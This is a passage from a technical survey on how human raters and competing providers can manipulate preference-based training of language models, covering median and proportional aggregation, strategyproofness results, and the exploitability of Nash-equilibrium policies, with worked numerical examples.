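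Suppose two providers with equal weight can choose any position from 0 to 6, and their targets are 1 and 4. If both are honest, the model lands at 2.5. The first provider has a reason to move lower and the second to move higher, until they reach 0 and 6 and the model lands at 3. If the targets are 1 and 2 instead, the first provider again goes to 0. The second has to supply data at 4, in the upper half of the range, to put the model exactly on its target of 2, in the lower half.

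Wu and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where each provider picks a definite position, at most one provider stops short of the limit if all their targets differ. A provider short of the limit would move further unless the model were already on its target, and the model can't be on two different targets at once. Providers can reach such an equilibrium without knowing each other's targets, by taking turns responding to the data the others last supplied. However, the result depends on the model being a plain average of its data, and a trained network can respond to extreme data in other ways.

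Using the median instead of the average, as in the previous section's example of response length, removes this incentive. Suppose five raters say how formal they want a model to be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true ideals are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9.

| What the raters do | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 5.0 | 5 |
| The rater at 6 reports 10 | 5.8 | 5 |
| The rater at 3 reports 0 | 4.4 | 5 |
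| The rater at 6 opens two extra accounts, both reporting 10 | 6.4 | 6 |

Exaggeration moves the mean because the mean depends on the size of every report. The median depends only on how many reports lie on each side of it. The rater at 6 is already on the high side, so a higher report would not change it, and a report below 5 would move it away from the rater's ideal. The last row shows a way around this protection, which assumes that each person reports once.

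### What strategyproofness costs

Language model responses differ in many features, and raters can rank them in many ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof training procedure can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, where *k* is the number of raters, however many comparisons it collects.

The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. All other responses are worth almost nothing. The best policy gives the shared second choice, for an average value of 0.99. By Gibbard's theorem, only lotteries over one-rater and two-response rules are strategyproof. A one-rater rule picks that rater's favourite, which gives an average of about 0.1. A two-response rule can do well only if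 it includes the shared second choice, and the proof uses so many possible second choices that these rules nearly always leave it out.

This is a worst case, in which almost everyone's favourite is worthless to everyone else, and it assumes that raters might hold any ranking of the responses. To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use medians, in a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). The method fits separate weights to each rater's comparisons, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature, calculates the lowest value each policy could have within the margins, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

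The key assumption is that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. Each feature becomes a majority vote between more and less, so with perfect knowledge of the reported weights, nobody gains by lying. With limited data, an estimated weight near zero can come out with the wrong sign, so a rater may still gain a little by overstating it. The gain is at most proportional to

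$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of features. The factor κᵢ is large when the pairs shown to rater *i* reveal little about some of the policies that a lie could produce. Raters can't change κᵢ, because it depends only on the pairs, but whoever chooses the pairs can.

Real features often trade off against each other, since a response can't be both very thorough and very short. The guarantee can then fail even with perfect data. Suppose a policy can have any levels of two features whose squares add up to at most 1. The best policy then has the features in the same ratio as their median weights. One rater gives both features a weight of 1, and their report determines the first median, but the other raters fix the second at 0.5. If this rater reports honestly, the policy has twice as much of the first feature as the second. If they instead report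 a weight of 0.5 for the first feature, they get the equal balance they want.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the method's loss of welfare shrinks roughly like √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), given good coverage. Holding the second term steady when the number of raters doubles requires four times as many comparisons from each rater. Arena's early visitors each cast far too few votes for the method to fit their weights. The first term comes from using the median weight in place of the average, which works if raters' weights are spread symmetrically. In a skewed population, the median and average differ however many raters take part. If 60 of 100 raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 40 give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the method would suppress a feature that raises average welfare.

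### Impact space and the return of random dictatorship

The median method avoids the impossibility theorem by holding a separate two-way vote on each feature. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, get a similar result by voting on each prompt. They treat a deployed model as facing a stream of choices between two responses, *y* and *y*′, and again assume that raters value responses through weighted features. They summarise the model's behaviour in one vector, its impact:

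$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(\varphi(y)-\varphi(y')\big)\Big],$$

where *p* is the probability that the model picks *y*, and the average runs over the choices it faces. The model's value to rater *i*, compared with tossing a coin each time, is θᵢ · ψ. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for every rater. The set of all achievable impacts, which the paper calls impact space, is convex, so any average of achievable impacts is also achievable, at least to arbitrary precision.

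A procedure is strategyproof exactly when the other raters' reports determine a menu of impacts available to each rater, and the procedure selects the one that the rater's own report ranks highest. A rater who lies can't add anything to the menu and might get a worse impact from it. This has to hold for every rater at once, and economists don't have a full list of the rules that satisfy this condition, even for lotteries over a few alternatives.

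Wojtowicz and colleagues identify one large family of such rules, called voting by issues. For each pair of responses, raters only say which one they prefer. Extra support must never reduce a response's chance of being the model's choice, and unanimous support must make it certain. Majority voting on each pair qualifies. So does picking a response with probability equal to its share of support, which has the same impact as random dictatorship. Under random dictatorship, a developer draws one rater at random and deploys that rater's ideal model, so each response wins with probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it. Because values are linear in impact, all raters are indifferent between that lottery and a single model that mixes its answers in the same proportions. Gibbard's theorem rules out almost every rule except random dictatorship because it allows raters to have any utilities.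 Linear values are a narrower case, so majority voting on each pair is also safe here.

Ordinary RLHF is close to random dictatorship in this setting. Suppose raters label the same mix of pairs that the model later faces, and each rater provides a fixed share of the labels on every pair. The trained model's impact is then the average of the impacts the raters would produce individually, weighted by their shares of the labels. Raters who waver influence the model less than raters who never waver, so everyone gains by exaggerating. If all raters exaggerate as much as possible, each gets their ideal impact in proportion to their share of the labels, which is random dictatorship. No rater can then gain by lying further.

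This seems to conflict with the previous section's example of 100 raters, where three false reports changed what an RLHF policy wrote, but the two policies use their scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model picks between two responses at exactly the rate the fitted scores predict, which is β = 1 in the earlier formula. The earlier example had three responses and β = 0.1, so the policy magnified small differences in score.

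Random dictatorship depends on how many raters prefer each answer, but not on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose nine raters each gain one unit from an answer and a tenth loses 9.5 units. The answer lowers total welfare, but random dictatorship chooses it 90% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. They didn't find such extreme patterns in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In these data, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and lost less where raters agreed more. The language-model data covered 2,387 annotators, with responses reduced to 15 features, so the result doesn't reflect preferences that those features miss.

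### Limiting a group's gain to its size

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows some incentive to lie but limits what a group of raters, defined as everyone with the same favourite response, can gain from it. Under its condition, population-bounded manipulability, a group that makes up a share *w* of the raters can report any rankings, but the policy must give the group's favourite with probability at most γ₁*w* + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add to 1. Only a group that includes every rater can then make its favourite certain. Neither RLHF without a penalty for drifting nor the equilibrium of the preference game meets this condition, because both always give the majority's response when there are two options, even if raters split 51 to 49.

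Random dictatorship meets the condition perfectly, but a developer who sees only pooled comparisons can't carry it out, because populations with different shares of first choices can produce the same win rates. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the developer knows each rater's weights. Kim and colleagues instead use the pooled win rates to find *u*, each response's lowest win rate against any other response. A group's share of the raters can't exceed its favourite's *u*, because its members vote for that favourite in every comparison that includes it. Their policy gives each response with probability proportional to its *u*.

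A lying group can't raise its favourite's *u*, since honest members already vote for it every time. It can only lower the other responses' values, and each of these stays at or above the share of raters who rank that response first. The values of the other responses therefore add up to at least 1 − *w*, so the favourite's probability is at most

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w} \;\le\; \frac{1+w}{2}.$$

For the 100 raters of the previous section, *u* is 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.10 for C. The policy gives A 46% of the time, B 45% and C 9%, very close to the numbers of raters who rank each first (46, 44 and 10). The three false reports that put B ahead in the Bradley–Terry ranking have no effect here. B's supporters need at least 40 false votes for C over A to change the policy, and if all 44 lie, B's probability rises by only about two percentage points, to 46.7%.

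But A appears less than half the time, even though it beats both other responses in majority votes. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can give every group's favourite a guaranteed fraction of the group's share and also always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. They add a setting that concentrates the policy on responses with high *u*, and at the extreme the policy always picks the Condorcet winner. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, when a group lied, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under the preference-game equilibrium and 0.09 under a mild version of the new method. But the fully proportional policy beat a random choice of film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

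The same trade-off appeared in a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on invented preferences about colours. The proportional version beat the starting model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. On more ordinary prompts, the difference was less than one percentage point. These language-model tests measured proportionality and win rates but did not measure the effect of lying.

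### Payments, track records and peers

Another approach is to charge raters for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) designs payments that make honest reports the best choice for groups whose reward models jointly train a policy. Its experiments train Llama 2 7B with reward models for harmlessness and humour. In the classic version of this idea, participants pay for the harm they cause to others. In the example with detail and humour, rater 1's lie switches the policy from *a* to *b*, and rater 2 loses 1/2. Rater 1 must then pay 1/2 out of the 3/4 they get from *b*, which leaves them with 1/4. An honest report would leave them with 1/2 and nothing to pay. Organisations that commission a model together might accept such charges, but annotators probably wouldn't, because they expect the developer to pay them.

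Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward instead of money. In each round, raters report the probability that customers will prefer one response to the other. The developer later observes which one customers preferred and multiplies each rater's weight by

$$1-\alpha\,(\text{average squared error}),$$

where α sets how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. Honesty minimises the expected error. A rater who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from saying so and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Hao and Duan prove that the system's total extra error, compared with following the best rater from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. With a plain average it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

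They also find that taking the median doesn't make raters truthful in their setting, because these raters want influence rather than an outcome closer to their ideal. Raters therefore do best by reporting whatever they expect the median to be. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends this kind of game to crowd workers who want either influence or payment. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that raters usually care about the final policy. Such a rater could gain influence through years of accurate reports and then use it on the few questions that matter to them. Hao and Duan's method also needs a right answer to check reports against. On a contested question of values, it would treat customers' preferences as the truth and reduce the influence of anyone who disagrees. Hao and Duan's simulations generate raters' preferences and the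 right answers at random, so they test the mathematics but not how people behave.

Peer prediction lets a developer score raters without knowing the right answer, for example by how well their reports help predict other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to work on payments in the 2000s, including Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. With a small Mistral model as the judge, larger Llama models got higher scores than smaller ones across 85 domains, and scores rose with accuracy. These models were answering questions and had no stake in the outcome. Human raters who coordinate could all give the same false report, and their reports would then predict each other perfectly.

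### Do raters have a reason to lie?

Most hired annotators have little to gain from any of these strategies. They earn the same whatever the model learns, and one rater among thousands can hardly change the model. Some may have no preference to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For a developer with a monitored team of annotators, careless or invented answers are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones.

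Developers also collect comparisons from the public, who may care a great deal about what a model learns. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that the usual checks on annotators, such as questions with known answers, don't work here because users write their own prompts. They propose showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and keeping votes only from users who prefer the stronger model's responses often enough. Their model of users covers a range from choosing at random to paying full attention. It doesn't include someone who votes honestly on most topics and falsely on one, and such a person could easily pass the filter.

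An organised group has more reason to lie than an individual, because its members can change the outcome together. It can also open extra accounts, which strategyproofness does not protect against. Two extra accounts were enough to move the median in the example with five raters. Under random dictatorship, a group's influence grows with its share of the accounts, and Kim and colleagues' limit also rises with that share. A developer would need to know how many people are behind the accounts before relying on any of these methods with public feedback.

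## Whether a deviating player can exploit the equilibrium of a preference game

The methods in the previous section limit what raters can gain by lying. A developer may also worry that competitors will study a released model and train another to beat it. The game-theoretic defense is to play an equilibrium, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed training language models to do that. In theory, no opponent can beat the resulting policy more than half the time. The proof is short, but it relies on conditions that real training rarely meets.

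### The preference game

In the preference game, introduced earlier, both players' policies answer a prompt *x* and a rater picks the better response. The preference function *P*(*y* ≻ *y*′ | *x*) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers *y* to *y*′. It need not come from any scores. Each player's payoff is its average win rate,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big],$$

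so one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. Since the game treats both players alike, a single policy π* can serve for both.

In Nash learning from human feedback, developers first fit a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely the first response is to be preferred. They then train a policy towards the equilibrium of the game that this model defines. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent preferences that form a cycle.

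In the earlier example of 100 raters judging A, B and C, the number of liars needed to put B ahead depended on how often C appeared in the comparisons. Munos and colleagues point out that an ideal preference model estimates each pair's win rate separately, so showing C more often would not change that number. With limited data, though, the model's accuracy still depends on how many similar pairs it was trained on, so whoever chooses the pairs keeps some influence.

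### Why no opponent wins more than half

Any policy wins exactly half its contests against an identical copy. Suppose both players use π*, so each wins half. At an equilibrium, a deviating player can't improve on that, and therefore

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) \le P(\pi^* \succ \pi^*) = \tfrac12 \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The equilibrium policy wins at least half its contests against any rival, so its exploitability is zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists when there are finitely many responses and players can choose among them at random.

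Randomness matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, A, B. Six of the nine then prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. If a policy always gives the same response, a rival can win two thirds of the comparisons by always giving the response that beats it, but a policy that chooses among the three with equal probability wins half against any rival.

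The 50% guarantee is an average over raters and doesn't protect a minority, as the 51–49 split in the previous section showed. It is also only a minimum. Against a rival that always gives C, the equal-thirds policy wins half its contests, while a policy that always gives B would win two thirds.

### The equilibrium as a voting rule

Let *M*(*y*, *y*′) be the share of raters who prefer *y* to *y*′ minus the share who prefer *y*′ to *y*. For a single prompt,

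$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12=\tfrac12\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,M(y,y')\,\pi'(y').$$

A policy wins at least half the time against every rival exactly when this sum is nonnegative for every π′. Voting theorists define a maximal lottery by the same condition, so the equilibrium policy and the maximal lottery are the same thing. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. According to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning researchers arrived at it in 2015 under the name "von Neumann winner".

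A maximal lottery always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. For the 100 raters, it picks A every time, and the three false reports that put B ahead in the Bradley–Terry ranking have no effect. Brandl and colleagues show that adding near-copies to a group of similar responses doesn't change the group's total probability if every rater ranks the group's responses next to each other. Flawed copies that raters can tell from the original, like A′ in the earlier example, don't help either. A′ loses to both A and B, so the maximal lottery never picks it, and A and B stay tied.

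Developers could also use a payoff other than the raw win rate, such as one that exaggerates large majorities. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the exact conditions on the payoff under which the equilibrium still always picks a Condorcet winner, and those under which it still stays inside the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group.

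If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a developer might want the policy to give A 60% of the time, but in the ordinary game it gives A every time. The paper also proves that no smooth payoff that a developer could learn from comparisons guarantees a unique equilibrium matching such a target, even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer who wants minority preferences to appear in proportion needs a different kind of method, such as the one by Kim and colleagues in the previous section.

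### What the penalty for drifting costs

As in RLHF, developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy μ, typically the model they started from. Munos and colleagues change the payoff to

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi') = P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from μ, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, but that policy no longer has the 50% guarantee, as Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, point out.

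Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time, and τ is 0.1. The regularised equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau}.$$

Against any mixture of A and B, A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's. The equilibrium odds of A to B are therefore the reference odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.72. The equilibrium policy therefore gives A about 23% of the time. A player who always gives A ties in those cases and wins 60% of the others, for a win rate of 57.7% when a tie counts as half a win.

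| Penalty weight τ | How often the equilibrium gives A | Win rate of a player who always gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.5% | 58.5% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 57.7% |
| 0.05 | 45.1% | 55.5% |
| 0.02 | 94.3% | 50.6% |

In the regularised game, deviating doesn't help the player who always gives A. The penalty for moving that far from the reference is about 0.23, which lowers the player's regularised payoff to 0.35. But a real competitor faces no such penalty. Users see only the two responses, and they prefer the competitor's 57.7% of the time.

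The definition of equilibrium still gives a limit on how much any rival can gain:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi^*) \;\le\; \tfrac12+\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\mu)\big].$$

A rival that stays close to the reference therefore can't win much more than half the time. The limit is useless for rivals that write very differently. If a rival always gives a response that the reference would write one time in a million, its divergence from the reference is 13.8, and with τ = 0.1 the limit on its win rate will usually be above 100%.

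Munos and colleagues note that a preference model, like the reward model in RLHF, may be less accurate on text unlike the reference policy's. This gives developers the same reason as in RLHF to keep the penalty for departing from that policy. But the penalty can also stop the trained policy from giving better responses that a rival can use.

### When a rater lies

The guarantee also assumes that the game uses the raters' real preferences. In the earlier example of nine raters whose preferences form a cycle, A leads B by 6–3. If one of the three raters who rank A, B, C reports preferring B to A and answers honestly about the other pairs, that lead drops to 5–4.

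In a three-way cycle, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. With honest votes all three margins are 3, so the probabilities are equal. After the lie, the margin between A and B is 1, and the probabilities become 3/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The liar's favourite rises from 33% to 43%, and their last choice falls from 33% to 14%. The liar is better off under any utilities consistent with their ranking. Reporting that A is worse than B makes A more likely because a stronger B lowers C's probability, and C is the only response that beats A.

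The lie also lets a rival beat the policy. A rival that always gives A now wins 54.8% of contests against it, measured by the nine raters' honest preferences. If the reported win rates differ from the true ones by at most δ on every pair, no rival can win more than ½ + δ of contests. The same limit applies to unintentional errors in the preference model, provided that δ is the model's largest error on any pair, including pairs missing from its training data.

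To describe such incentives in general, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) assume in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* that a rater prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the better response when one response is drawn from each.

| Property, under this comparison | Do maximal lotteries have it? |
|---|---|
| A rater never gains by staying away | Yes |
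| A rater who could be better off always gains by taking part | No |
| No lie helps if the outcome is certain before or after it | Yes, with a mild rule for ties |
| No lie ever helps | No |

*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) proves that a rater can't gain by staying away, and extends the result to groups. Let *p* be the lottery when everyone votes and *q* the lottery when a group stays away. All the raters together favour *p* over *q* or are evenly split, because *p* is maximal for them. The raters outside the group favour *q* over *p* or are evenly split, because *q* is maximal for them. The group's own total must then favour *p* or be evenly split, so its members can't all gain by staying away. Moulin showed in 1988 that no deterministic rule that always picks a Condorcet winner guarantees this.

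However, the result doesn't cover skipping a single pair, which raters of language models can do. If the rater in the example declines to compare A with B, A wins that pair 5–3. The lottery computed from win rates then becomes 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11, which the rater prefers to equal thirds.

A Condorcet winner gives some protection against lies because it makes the outcome certain, but that protection depends on how raters compare lotteries. Suppose three raters rank the responses B, A, C; A, B, C; and C, A, B. A beats both others 2–1 and always wins. If the first rater reports B, C, A instead, the votes form a cycle and each response wins with probability one third. That rater is now as likely to get something better than A as something worse, so the lie doesn't count as a gain in the table. But if they value B at 1, A at 0.2 and C at 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.2 to 0.4,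 so it counts as a gain under Gibbard's theorem, which uses expected utility.

Large margins make it harder to change the outcome by lying. Among the 100 raters, it takes 41 false reports of C over A to change the outcome, the same number as under the Copeland rule. If all 44 raters who rank the responses B, A, C falsely reported preferring C to A, A would still win 89% of the time, B would win 9% and C 2%.

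Brandt and colleagues prove that every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner has the same weakness when there are at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters, five or more. Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes gain by lying, even by their comparison. With only three alternatives, a rule can avoid this by picking the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise giving each alternative a probability of one third. Under that rule, the lie by one of the nine raters would not have changed the result.

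It isn't clear how often language-model responses form cycles. Studies that Brandl, Brandt and Seedig review found a Condorcet winner in most real political elections. In one simulation with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with fifty. A language model can write far more than fifty responses to a prompt, though many of them would be paraphrases.

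### What adding a response can do

Adding copies of a response doesn't change the outcome, but adding a new response that creates a cycle can. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, give an example with three honest raters. Two prefer A to B, so A always wins. Someone then adds C, which beats A 2–1 and loses to B 2–1. The maximal lottery now picks each response with probability one third, so B's chance has risen from zero even though no rater changed their vote.

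Someone who wants B to win could therefore look for a response that beats A but loses to B. In training, they would need influence over which responses the developer samples and compares. On a leaderboard that used equilibrium ranking, a provider could try this by entering another model. Random dictatorship doesn't have this problem, because a new response can only take first choices away from existing ones.

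### Training that circles the equilibrium

Even with honest raters and no penalty, a developer has to find the equilibrium. The obvious method is self-play, in which training compares the policy's responses with each other and favours those that win most often. One standard version, multiplicative weights, multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta w}$, where *w* is its win rate against the current policy and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

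With the nine honest raters, this method never settles unless it starts at equal thirds. When the policy gives A too often, C does best and becomes more common. That favours B, which favours A again. The circles also widen. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so each step multiplies the product of the three probabilities by

$$\frac{e^{1.5\eta}}{Z^3},$$

where *Z* is the rescaling factor. Since the policy's average win rate against itself is ½, *Z* is at least $e^{\eta/2}$, and the product can't grow. It shrinks at every step away from equal thirds, where it is largest. The policy ends up spending long periods near a single response, when a rival could beat it almost two times out of three.

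The average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. But using that average requires storing many copies of a large model and picking one at random for each response, so developers use the last policy instead. When Liu and colleagues tested several methods on an artificial game with three responses, iterative DPO and a self-play method called SPPO failed to reach the equilibrium. INPO, which keeps a penalty, reached the equilibrium of the game modified by that penalty.

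Munos and colleagues stabilise training by having the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They call this Nash-MD, after mirror descent, the optimisation method behind it. They prove that after *T* steps, the last policy's divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

Bringing this limit down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps with τ = 0.1 and about eight million with τ = 0.01. A developer who weakens the penalty to make the policy less exploitable may therefore need to train for much longer. The proof also assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately and freely, which isn't true of a neural network.

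COMAL, a method by Liu and colleagues, is designed to remove the effect of the penalty without weakening the penalty itself. It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. In the example where A beats B 60% of the time, each round with τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by 2.72.

| Round | How often the policy gives A | Win rate of a player who always gives A |
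|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 45% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 69% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 86% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 94% | 50.6% |

Liu and colleagues prove that this process reaches an equilibrium of the original game, even if each round is solved only approximately. Their main theorem assumes the game has an equilibrium that gives some probability to every response the starting model can write. This is a strong assumption, because when there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium gives every other response zero probability. The method still converges in the two-response example, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover that case.

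Tiapkin and colleagues study training that adjusts a network's parameters instead of the probabilities themselves. They prove that simple self-play converges if the penalty for departing from the reference policy is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy changes with its parameters. With a weaker penalty, it may become unstable. They add a second penalty that keeps each new policy close to a recent one, which removes the need for a strong penalty towards the reference. In practice, their method, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past parameters as the recent policy. The proof needs further assumptions about the network, including that a small gradient means the policy is close to optimal, up to some error. The method still leads to the regularised equilibrium, so a competitor that ignores the penalty can win more than half of comparisons against it.

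### Rivals that training never met

Liu and colleagues guarantee a 50% win rate only against rivals whose responses the starting model could also produce. In theory this excludes few rivals, because most language models give almost any text some tiny probability. But training relies on sampled responses, and a response with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to appear in a million samples.

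A rival could use such a response regularly. Suppose the preference model predicts that it would beat the policy 40% of the time, but real raters would prefer it 70% of the time. Training then won't adjust the policy to counter it, and the policy's true exploitability is at least 20 percentage points, even if the developer has solved the game exactly. The developer could find the error by collecting comparisons on unusual responses, but would first have to think of those responses.

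Deployment settings can also break the guarantee. Many systems let developers choose the most likely output at each step instead of sampling. In the nine-rater cycle, that would turn a policy that gives each of the three responses a third of the time into one that always gives the same response, and a rival could win 67% of contests against it. The setting does no harm on prompts with a Condorcet winner, because the exact equilibrium there gives only one response.

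### More competitors, more drafts and moving second

Users often have more than two models to choose from. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of equilibrium for any number of players, which is that no player gains by changing its policy alone. But with three or more players, this doesn't protect a player when several others change their policies, and the proof of the 50% guarantee no longer works.

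Suppose 40 of 100 raters rank the responses B, A, C; another 40 rank them C, A, B; and 20 rank them A, B, C. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the equilibrium policy of the two-player game always gives A, and no single rival can beat it. But if users with the same preferences see A, B and C from three providers and pick a favourite, A wins only 20% of the time, while B and C each win 40%.

Showing several drafts from each model can have a similar effect. Suppose each policy writes two responses and the user picks the best of all four. One policy always gives A, and its rival gives B or C with equal probability. Half the time, the rival's drafts include both B and C, and 80 of 100 raters prefer one of them to A. The other half, its two drafts are the same and it gets 40 votes. The rival wins 60% of contests on average, compared with 40% when each policy writes one draft. Varied responses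 can therefore give a policy an advantage when users choose among drafts, which the two-player equilibrium doesn't take into account.

The players may also move in turn, as in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses its best reply. An exact equilibrium policy keeps its 50% guarantee when the leader plays it, because the guarantee covers every possible rival, including one trained with full access to the leader's published parameters.

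The guarantee fails if the follower sees the actual response before writing its own. In the nine-rater cycle, a follower can answer A with C, B with A and C with B, and win two thirds of contests. A service that revises another model's answer before showing both to the user would have this advantage. The follower gains nothing when the leader's response is a Condorcet winner. Tiapkin and colleagues note that several researchers have extended Nash learning to games where one player leads and the other follows, which lack the symmetry that the proof of the 50% guarantee relies on.

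### What the experiments measured

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in a small game by checking every response and taking the highest win rate, because some single response is always a best reply to a fixed policy. Cai and colleagues describe a related measure, the duality gap, which adds up what each player could gain by deviating. When both players use the same policy in the unregularised game, the gap is twice the exploitability. Tiapkin and colleagues include the penalty in their definition of exploitability, so the policy that loses 57.7% of its contests has an exploitability of zero by their measure.

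For language models, nobody can check every response, so the papers mostly report win rates against other trained models. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated responses. The versions trained with COMAL won at least 60.2% (Llama) and 56.8% (Qwen) of comparisons against every other method tested, as judged by an automated preference model. COMAL did better than the alternatives, but none of them was trained to beat it.

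Munos and colleagues compared 14 models that summarise text, using PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. One version of Nash-MD beat all 13 others, with win rates from 53% to 98%, including 59.8% against an RLHF model. This version competed mostly against itself, with a small share of the reference policy mixed in. Munos and colleagues caution that they didn't tune the methods fully and that the RLHF model relied on a different kind of learned model, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better.

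One of the 14 models was trained as a best response, but to the starting model rather than to a model near equilibrium. It beat the starting model 94.3% of the time. Every other trained model did better against the same target, including the RLHF model, at 99.0%. The best-response model was trained with a penalty and a different judge, which may explain the result. Still, using it to measure the starting model's exploitability would have given 44 percentage points, when the true figure was at least 49. A direct test of the 50% guarantee would hold a finished Nash policy fixed and train new models only to beat it. Even then, if they failed, the reason could be that the new models were weak.

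## Models of fallible raters and what a competing model gains from their errors

The preference game's 50% guarantee is based on raters' choices, even when those choices are mistaken. If most raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a correct one, the equilibrium policy gives the wrong answer and still has zero exploitability. How much a competing model can gain from raters' mistakes depends mostly on whether it can predict those mistakes.

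### Noisy raters and biased raters

A Boltzmann-rational rater chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the responses' true values as the scores. This rater makes mistakes but still prefers the better response more than half the time, so a competing model has no systematic error to exploit. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that unlimited comparisons from such a rater reveal the value of every outcome, up to an added constant.

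Carelessness does little harm either, at least in theory. If a rater tosses a coin in a share ε of comparisons, every win rate moves towards 50% in the same proportion:

$$P_\varepsilon(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12=(1-\varepsilon)\big(P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\big).$$

If raters decide a fraction ε of comparisons by coin toss, a policy that no rival could beat remains unbeatable. But when developers penalise drifting from the starting model, the coin tosses have the same effect as raising the penalty weight from τ to τ/(1 − ε). In the earlier example, where A beats B 60% of the time and τ is 0.1, coin tosses in half of the comparisons reduce how often the equilibrium policy gives A from 23% to 15.5%.

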